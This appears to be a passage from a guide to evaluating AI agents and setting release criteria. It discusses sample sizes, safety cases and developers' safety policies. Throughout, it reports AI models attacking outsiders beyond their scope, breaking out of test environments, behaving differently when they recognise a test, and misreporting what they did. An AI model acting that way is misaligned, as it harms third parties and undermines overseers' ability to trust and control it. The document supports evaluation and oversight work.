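AISI later built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route through them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT‑6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT‑6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT‑5.6 Sol never solved it. With only 12 runs, the interval for GPT‑6.2 Astra's success rate is still about 76 to 100%, but the gap between the Astra models and Sol is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

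However, a network misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The result was highly repeatable, but it measured what the model can do once it is partly inside the network. AISI plans to test both an outside and an inside starting position in the next version.

### GPT‑6 Astra in full simulation

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested at AISI whether a model would go beyond its instructions when it was stuck. They gave each model a difficult security challenge with a specified target and checked whether it would attack outsiders whose software the target used. An internal version of Petri simulated all the tools, so the models could not affect real systems.

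GPT‑6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT‑5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT‑5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Even if each scenario counted only once, the gap between Astra and Sol would be more than four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The tests give a much less certain estimate of how often Astra would do this elsewhere, because some test conditions raised the measured rate and others lowered it.

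| Condition | Likely effect on Astra's 29.2% |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity, were off | Higher than with the safeguards on |
| The scenario-writing model had guidance on what tends to bring out the behaviour | Higher than in a random sample of security tests |
| Most runs opened with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed | Possibly higher, since few permitted options seemed to remain |
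| Runs stopped after 200 turns, sometimes partway through an attack | Lower than with more time |
| Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real | Unknown |

The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behaviour in early testing, Astra attacked outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. The shop could similarly tell its agent explicitly that it may pay only for the damage listed in the policy, but 4 attacks in 49 runs is still too many to rely on an instruction alone.

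The simulated user also mattered. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", and treated this as permission in 44% of runs. A human supervisor might have refused. The message is standard in the harness AISI uses, and agents that work unattended may well receive similar ones, so the condition is plausible. But a team repeating the test with a different automated reply could easily get a different rate.

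### Do simulated results carry over?

OpenAI's replay and AISI's simulation rank the same two models in opposite order. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol on the Codex tasks, but completed more than four times as many attacks in AISI's scenarios. Both results can be right, because the Codex tasks came from ordinary work inside OpenAI, while AISI put the models under pressure in a security test with the classifiers off. The replay is more relevant to a company that wants an everyday coding assistant, while AISI's result should concern one that plans to run security tests.

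Artificial tests can also exaggerate an improvement. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares several of OpenAI's results. In a "honeypot", a test that tempts the model to misbehave, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for Sol to zero for Astra. In realistic work settings the improvement was only two- to threefold, and the milder flags in the Codex replay were almost as common as before. The post argues that OpenAI trained away particular kinds of misbehaviour without fixing the underlying problem. The numbers would also fit a simpler explanation, that a model can recognise and refuse blatant temptations more easily than ambiguous ones. Either way, the realistic settings are the better guide to how Astra behaves at work.

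AISI also had a rare chance to compare a simulation with a real event. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project run by people with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the task with simulated tools from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

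When asked directly and given enough of this information, the model usually said, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A test made only of questions would therefore have suggested that Mythos 5 could be trusted, whereas the simulation reproduced what it had actually done. This is a good argument for simulations, although the researchers knew what to look for. AISI acknowledges that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

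Evaluation awareness complicates both of AISI's studies. The institute believes Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it recognised the simulation, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 generally held back in the follow-up study when it suspected that its conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

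Realism is also hard to maintain as models improve. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reported in April that none of the models tested could reliably tell the simulated records from real deployment data. By September, Astra was pointing out genuine errors in AISI's simulation, and also reporting some that reviewers could not find. Small clues can reveal a lot. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators despite the countermeasures.

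Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, since it might say the same in real use. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested.

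Technical ranges have a different problem, because the software works but the network around it is simplified. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what Zero Energy lacked: a security team, real users, cloud services and the clutter of old systems that most organisations have. A standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulated network. These omissions don't all make the range easier to attack than a real network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

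### Checking the simulation against real logs

Singapore AISI recommends comparing artificial test data with real user logs, the language people use and known unusual cases. The shop can start by measuring how long customers' messages are, how many include an order number, how often customers give up and how often the payment system times out. If 30% of real customers leave out the order number but every artificial customer supplies it, the simulation is too easy.

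A stronger check is to run the old agent in the simulation, because the shop already knows how it performs with real customers. Suppose it passes 9% of live conversations to an employee but only 3% of simulated ones. The engineers read the transcripts and find that the simulated customers never get angry or change their story. They rewrite the simulated customers' instructions and rerun the old agent until the two rates are close. As with the test suite, they should set aside another month's logs for the final check.

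The shop can also give an employee 100 transcripts, half real and half simulated, and ask which are which. Someone guessing will usually get between 40 and 60 right. If she gets 85 right, the engineers should ask how she recognized the simulated ones. They can also ask a language model to sort the transcripts, since the agent may detect signs of simulation that an employee misses.

Even so, the simulation may not suit the new agent. If the new agent asks customers for photos and the old one never did, the logs can't show how customers will react. The shop can find out only by letting the new agent talk to a few of them in a trial where an employee approves the refunds.

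### Keeping the test away from real systems

Several evaluations in 2026 affected real organisations. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach by AI agents. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal security evaluations. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the open internet.

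In AISI's July incident, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not have to escape to get online. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, partly because a maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second outside tester disclosed more cases on the same day.

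Errors in the test contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack but did not cover how they could use the internet. Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so better instructions alone would not have prevented all of the misbehavior.

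The open connection also made the results harder to interpret. One agent left messages, accounts and other material on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs started from a different state than the earlier ones, even if AISI had perfectly restored its own machines. The count of nine runs out of 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do it again.

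AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

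Cutting off the internet has a cost, because real attackers have it, and a model without it may look less capable than it is. AISI nevertheless ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A team can often compromise by copying the necessary tools into the test environment beforehand. Before any run, it should verify the following:

- **Connections.** List every outside system the test can reach, and confirm that the others are blocked by sending harmless requests to them.
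- **Accounts and data.** Replace live passwords, payment keys and customer addresses with dummy ones.
- **Instructions.** State what the agent may do, which outside services it may use, and that everything else is off limits.
- **Solvability.** Have a person or a script complete the task by the intended route.
- **Starting state.** Compare it with the written description, then do a trial run and check that the reset removes everything the agent changed.
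- **Supervision.** Have someone, or a program, watch the run as it happens, and test the switch that stops it.

A capable model can help with the first of these checks. AISI used several models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform, and one found a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Routine review would probably have missed the flaw, and the work cost less than £150.

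The shop's engineers go through the list before their first full simulation. They find that the refund tool is connected to the dummy payment system, but the agent's email tool still uses the live mail server, and the test orders contain real customers' addresses. Without the check, the simulation would have emailed hundreds of people to confirm refunds they would never receive.

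## Writing the criteria for release

After the repairs, the updated refund agent handles 79.6% of the shop's 500 cases correctly, compared with 79.0% for the old one. Before the manager can decide whether to release it, she has to decide how good it needs to be. It meets the standard if she wants an agent about as good as the old one, but falls far short if she wants 90%.

She is a little late to set a margin for this comparison, because the results already suggest that the update is at most 2.5 points worse. If she now announces that 3 points worse would be acceptable, she has picked a margin she knows the update meets, so she should check it on fresh cases. The overall score also doesn't show how often the agent pays money that the refund policy doesn't allow, which is the failure she worries about most. Nobody has measured that on a random sample, so she can still set a limit for it before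 she sees the result.

### Forms a criterion can take

The simplest criterion is an absolute limit, such as unauthorised refunds on fewer than 1% of requests. It means the same thing from one update to the next, and an outsider can check it without knowing anything about the old agent. Justifying the number is harder. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, complained that AI developers' early safety frameworks lacked a rigorous justification for their quantitative thresholds. The shop can base its limit on how much it can afford to lose. At 2,000 requests a week, a 1% rate means about 20 unauthorised refunds, which cost at most 2,000 dollars under the 100-dollar cap. If the owner would accept only five a week, the limit has to be 0.25%.

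A criterion can also require the candidate to be no worse than the current version. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra after such a comparison. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had regressed from GPT‑6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could see that the new model was worse without deciding how much deception is acceptable.

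But the current version may be bad, as GPT‑4o's predecessor was, and small losses add up. If each update is allowed to be up to 3 points worse than the last, five updates can lower the score by 15 points without breaking the rule. The shop should therefore also compare each candidate with one fixed older version. Jarmak adds that the old version has to stay runnable, and that promotion should stop if that version suddenly fails its own tests, because something in the test set-up has then changed.

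Small differences also take a lot of data to prove. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested a cautious statistical method for certifying which of an agent's possible next actions is best. When the true gap in success was 40 percentage points, the method certified the best action 97.9% of the time after 128 runs per action. When the gap was 6 points, it did so less than 0.1% of the time even after 512 runs. A paired comparison on the same cases usually needs less data, but a team that requires a margin of half a point will still need a lot.

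Instead of a score, the manager can require a safeguard, such as a payment system that rejects any refund above 100 dollars. The UK government described this approach for AI developers in 2023. Developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and prepare to pause if those protections aren't in place. A safeguard limits the damage even when the agent is wrong, and engineers can test it directly. Some actions always need one. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describe their company's software, which lets an agent do routine tasks unsupervised once it has built up a clean record. The software never extends this permission to 13 kinds of action, including deleting a code repository and changing access rights, because they are irreversible however clean the agent's record is. The weakness of a safeguard is that the agent may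 depend on it constantly without anyone noticing until it fails.

An expert can judge things that no test measures, such as the tone that bothered OpenAI's testers in the April 2025 update. US federal agencies combine expert approval with testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes rules that require an agency to test high-impact AI in conditions that reflect the real world, write an impact assessment, and have an independent reviewer inside the agency look for gaps in it. But a second expert may decide differently, and an expert who reports to the person who wants the launch is under pressure. Approval works better as a criterion if the shop writes down who gives it, what they must have read, and what question they are answering. A specific question, such as "Would you let this agent deal with your angriest customer unsupervised?", gets a more useful answer than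 "Are you happy with it?"

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

In the shop, the main claim might be that the updated agent can safely pay refunds of up to 100 dollars without an employee for the next three months. This depends on several narrower claims: the agent makes unauthorised refunds on fewer than 1% of requests, the payment system enforces the cap whatever the agent does, staff can switch back to the old agent within an hour, and the test requests resemble the ones customers will send. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a sale brings in thousands of customers with a new kind of complaint,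 the last claim fails, and the 1% figure no longer supports the main claim even though nobody has found an error in it.

A safety case includes the reasoning for why a system is safe to release, which readers of a list of scores have to guess. But it is usually written by people who want to release the system, and a skilled writer can make a gap in the argument hard to see.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases well before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that score well.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such arguments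 will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft, because new abilities bring behaviour nobody has seen before.

The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors what it does. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company carries out a plan to pause every run that depends on that argument. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

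The dissent seems the most valuable part, since it makes somebody responsible for finding the gap. But the proposal is narrower than its title may suggest. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries about any approach that works through a list of known risks, and doubts that even full compliance would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

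Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs produced "more evidence of alignment". A good safety case would state how much evidence is enough and why. By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

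### Blocking and tracked evaluations

Every criterion also needs a consequence, so developers have to decide which evaluations are blocking and which they only track. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks a run.

A test should block a release only if the shop trusts its scoring, has agreed on a limit, and would really delay a launch over the result. Tests sometimes fail good candidates, either by chance or because a case is broken, and each added blocking test makes a false alarm more likely. If the shop has ten independent blocking tests and each wrongly fails a good agent 2% of the time, about 18% of good updates will hit at least one false alarm. After a few of these, staff learn to ignore failures, including the real ones.

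New tests can start out as tracked, but the danger is that they stay that way, as OpenAI's tests for hallucination and deception had until the GPT‑4o affair. One remedy is a middle setting. Jarmak describes a project whose automatic check ends in a pass, a warning or a failure. The check combines a statistical comparison with a minimum size of change, so that neither chance nor a real but trivial difference decides the release. In the shop, a warning on politeness could require the head of support to read 30 conversations and write a paragraph before the release goes ahead.

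### Showing that failures are rarer than 1%

The manager settles on this blocking criterion: the agent makes an unauthorised refund on fewer than 1% of requests, with 95% confidence. An agent whose true rate is 1% or higher must therefore have at most a 5% chance of passing. As in the staff's afternoon of testing, an agent at exactly 1% gets through *n* independent, randomly chosen requests without a failure 0.99^*n* of the time. With no failures allowed, the shop therefore needs

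0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

which means 299 requests without an unauthorised refund. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the handy approximation that *n* clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*. For the owner's stricter limit of 0.25%, the exact formula gives 1,197. Taneja and Weber use it to criticise a common rule that trusts an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

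The 95% is how often a bad agent fails the test, not the probability that an agent that passes is good. That probability also depends on how many bad agents the shop tests.

A zero-failure test also often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3%, less than a third of the limit, passes only 0.997^299 of the time, or about 41%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends choosing a sample size that limits the chances of both accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. The shop can do that by testing more requests and allowing a few failures.

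| Unauthorised refunds allowed | Requests needed | Chance that an agent at 0.3% passes | Chance that an agent at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% | 5% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 90% | 5% |

The required sample size rises steeply for agents close to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) also found this when calculating sample sizes for a simulated robot. An agent at 0.5% would need a test of more than 1,900 requests for an 80% chance of passing, so improving the agent may take less work.

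The manager chooses the row that allows up to three failures in 773 requests. At 20 cents a conversation, the test costs about 155 dollars, plus the time staff need to check the refunds the agent paid. She must choose the row before the test begins. Suppose she plans for 299 requests with no failures, sees one failure, and then adds 174 requests so that she can use the second row. An agent that fails exactly 1% of requests now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Some valid methods do let testers stop early or continue depending on the results, but they have to be planned from the start. *Physical AI* cites one for comparing robots that needs up to 32% fewer trials.

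### Retesting and reserved cases

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a team repeats the whole test until the agent passes. An agent at exactly 1% passes the 299-request test about 5% of the time. In ten independent attempts, each on new requests, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9505^10), although the agent has not improved. A release record that contains only the last attempt looks the same as the record of a first-time pass.

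So the shop has to count attempts, and it can allow for extra ones by setting the number in advance. To keep the overall risk of passing an agent that fails on 1% of requests at 5%, it can divide the 5% equally among the attempts. If it allows three attempts, each needs 408 clean requests, and if it allows ten, each needs 528. The engineers may argue, perhaps correctly, that they fixed something between attempts. But a bad agent with a useless fix also gets another try, and the shop can't use the test to distinguish a useful fix from a useless one in advance.

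Reusing the same requests is worse, because the engineers can read the three or so that failed and patch the instructions for those cases. A reserved set is therefore used up once they have read its failures. The shop can then add its cases to the permanent set of past failures, and at 2,000 requests a week, it won't run out of new ones.

All these numbers depend on assumptions that the calculations don't test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against treating statistical certificates for agents as unconditional safety claims, because they hold only under their stated assumptions. Here the assumptions include that requests are independent and come from ordinary customers, so the shop needs a separate criterion for deliberate attacks on the agent.

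Taneja and Weber describe another bias that arises in supervised trials. If an employee approves each refund and turns down the bad ones, a month without unauthorised refunds may be due to her checks rather than the agent's reliability. To learn how the agent would do without her, the shop should count every unauthorised refund the agent proposed, including those she stopped.

### Fixed limits and launch dates

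Many engineers distrust this approach. They say that once a team knows the limit is three failures in 773, it will work on whatever the test counts and neglect the rest. The earlier evidence gives them good reason. Training on data from Chatbot Arena doubled a model's win rate on similar prompts, and GPT‑4o passed all its blocking tests because none of them covered flattery. Reserved cases help against training to the test, but not against gaps in what it measures, since a new sample of requests scored in the same way would miss the same failures.

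The usual reply is that if nobody fixes the criteria, the launch date will determine the release. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Neither proves that OpenAI lowered a particular standard, since Leike spoke in general terms and a shorter test can be a more efficient one. A written sample size would let people tell whether a standard had been lowered. If the shop has time for only 300 of its 773 requests, everyone can see that it hasn't met the criterion and why.

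Companies that rely on unwritten judgement don't always put the schedule first. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. In the same article, OpenAI says that its own pause in September hurt it competitively and asks for common standards so that slower companies don't lose out, which suggests that it does feel pressure to release quickly.

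Companies can change written criteria too. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework covers. Critics objected, though one researcher told Fortune (2025) that the company might now handle the risk through its usage rules instead. The critics could see the removal because the framework was public. If a company had been weighing persuasion informally and stopped, outsiders would probably never have known.

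On balance, the case for writing limits down is stronger. The engineers object to what the limits leave out, and the shop can fix that by making informal findings a formal part of the decision, but it has no similar way to fix an unwritten standard.

### From criteria to a release record

The shop can put all this into practice in five steps.

1. Write the criteria, with their limits, sample sizes and number of attempts, before anyone runs the reserved cases, and date the page. If experience shows that a limit is wrong, change it for the next candidate and give the page a new version number.
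2. Name the exact configuration. If the engineers change the instructions after a pass, they have a new candidate, and the old pass belongs to the old one. The shop should also check that its supplier permits testing. Ho and colleagues tell of a law school whose draft contract for an AI product banned any "test or review" until last-minute negotiations removed the clause.
3. Decide what happens when evidence is missing or conflicts. A crashed test is neither a pass nor a failure, and the release waits for a rerun. A result can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials against a required 85%. The score is 90%, but the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the agent hasn't shown that it meets the requirement. OpenAI has a similar default for live alerts about serious security violations, according to Help Net Security: staff should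 pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For conflicts, the shop can rule that a good trial with customers never cancels a failed blocking test.
4. Give informal findings a defined weight. Any unauthorised refund that a tester can reproduce blocks the release until the engineers have dealt with it, whatever the suite's score. If two of the three testers independently write that something feels wrong, the release waits two days while someone builds a test for it. A lone objection goes into the record.
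5. Record every exception with its reason, its limits and an end date.

Jarmak's sample release record has only seven lines, including the candidate, the baseline, the test set version and a promotion rule that the team recorded before the run. The shop's record might look like this.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Refund agent 4.2: supplier's model of 3 March, instructions v17, 20 steps, 100-dollar cap |
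| Criteria | Version 1, 9 March, before any run on the reserved requests |
| Unauthorised refunds (blocking) | Limit 3 in 773; result 2; first attempt; **pass** |
| Correct outcomes against the old agent (blocking) | Limit 3 points worse, at the low end of the interval; result 0.5 points better, plus or minus 2.5; **pass** |
| Past failures, 25 cases run five times each (blocking) | Limit 0; result one double refund in 125 runs; **fail** |
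| Hands-on testing | One of three testers objects that the agent gives in to angry customers |
| Exception | Double refund: until 30 April, an employee approves every second refund on an order |
| Decision | Limited trial with 5% of customers from 20 March, signed by the manager |

The record is more useful because it includes a failure. A reader in May can see that the manager knew about the double refund, what she did about it and when the arrangement was due to end. Strictly, adding the employee's approval makes this a new configuration. The approval can only hold payments back, so the manager lets the result on unauthorised refunds stand, and she should record that too. If the next update needs the same exception, the engineers haven't fixed the fault, and she should stop calling the exception temporary.

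## Who sets the criteria and who can stop a release

The manager who signed the shop's release record also wrote the criteria in it. She allowed the agent at most three unauthorised refunds in 773 requests, but set no separate limit on wrongly refusing refunds that customers were owed. Wrongful refusals count only towards the overall score, which is allowed to fall by up to 3 points, or about 60 requests a week. An unauthorised refund costs the shop money, while a wrongful refusal saves it some. The manager acted in good faith, setting a limit on the failure that her job gave her reasons to worry about.

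### Six possible authors

Other people could have written the criteria, and each would have brought different knowledge and different interests.

| Who writes the criteria | What they know | What they gain from a release | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | How the system works and where its tests are weak | Finished work, and perhaps a bonus | Their managers |
| Internal safety group | Past failures and likely attacks | Little directly, though they share in the company's success | The managers who appoint them |
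| Senior management or the board | Costs, competitors and a summary of the tests | Revenue and a higher share price | The board can overrule management, and shareholders can replace the board |
| Customer | What a failure would cost their own business | A better or cheaper product | The supplier, by refusing the contract |
| Standards body | What many companies do, in general terms | Nothing from any one release, though members from industry may prefer easy standards | Whoever decides whether to adopt the standard |
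| Legislator | What the public will tolerate, but rarely how the system works | Nothing directly, apart from jobs and tax revenue | Courts and voters |

The people who know a system best usually gain the most from releasing it, so it makes sense for the shop to divide the work. The engineers can write the test cases. The head of support, who hears the complaints, is better placed to say which mistakes hurt customers. The shop's owner can waive any limit except one that the payment company puts in its contract. For example, the company could switch off automatic refunds if more than 1% of them lead to a dispute.

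### When nobody has said who decides

When evaluation is informal, people often don't know who may stop a release until somebody tries. Suppose that for last year's update, the shop's engineers assumed the head of support would speak up if she disliked the new agent. She tried it for an hour and had doubts, but assumed the engineers had already approved it. The owner had announced a date, so the update went out, although nobody had decided it was good enough. OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position with GPT‑4o, because no rule required anyone to act on their doubts.

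A written framework can name the person who decides whether to release a model, but that person may also be free to rewrite the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks for their most advanced models. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in how much power they give people outside the executive team.

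### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so it does not cover problems such as a chatbot flattering its users.

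OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all the final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can reject its advice or decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

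The advisory group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests, for which OpenAI has set "indicative thresholds" in advance. A score above a threshold isn't conclusive, because the group also considers how sound the test was and can ask for deeper study, such as red teaming by experts. The Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a threshold the safeguard must reach.

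Outsiders can contribute evidence if OpenAI wants it, but they have no vote. The company uses third-party evaluators when it decides that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available, and the advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion.

As with releases, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

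### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The Officer is an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect part of its board. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk assessment.

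The main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers what the models can do, how they behave, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic doesn't write a new report for every model, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. At each capability threshold, the policy calls for a strong argument that the system will not cause a catastrophe. It doesn't list tests with pass marks, and Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

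Outsiders have a larger role at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though they still can't stop a release. Anthropic must commission a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review. It approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Their criticism may therefore arrive after the decision, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

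Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Board approval makes this a stronger check than OpenAI's, because the executives can't amend the policy alone.

But Anthropic amended the text four times between late February and early July 2026. In April it gave the Trust the power to request external reviews. In July it stopped requiring that every employee with regular clearance receive the unredacted Risk Report and set a minimum of 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of some information.

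The July version also revised the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. It reasons that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. That seems defensible, but the threshold also determines when Anthropic must commission an external review, so redefining it can postpone outside scrutiny.

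### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

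Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

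Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

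Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and its recent delay in training a model shows that it can still stop without a rule requiring it to. But if it decides to continue, outsiders can no longer point to an unconditional promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that the commitments were always open to revision and that Anthropic is responsible for letting people think it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. He also thought some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He had argued for the change for about a year, so it was not a sudden response to one model or competitor.

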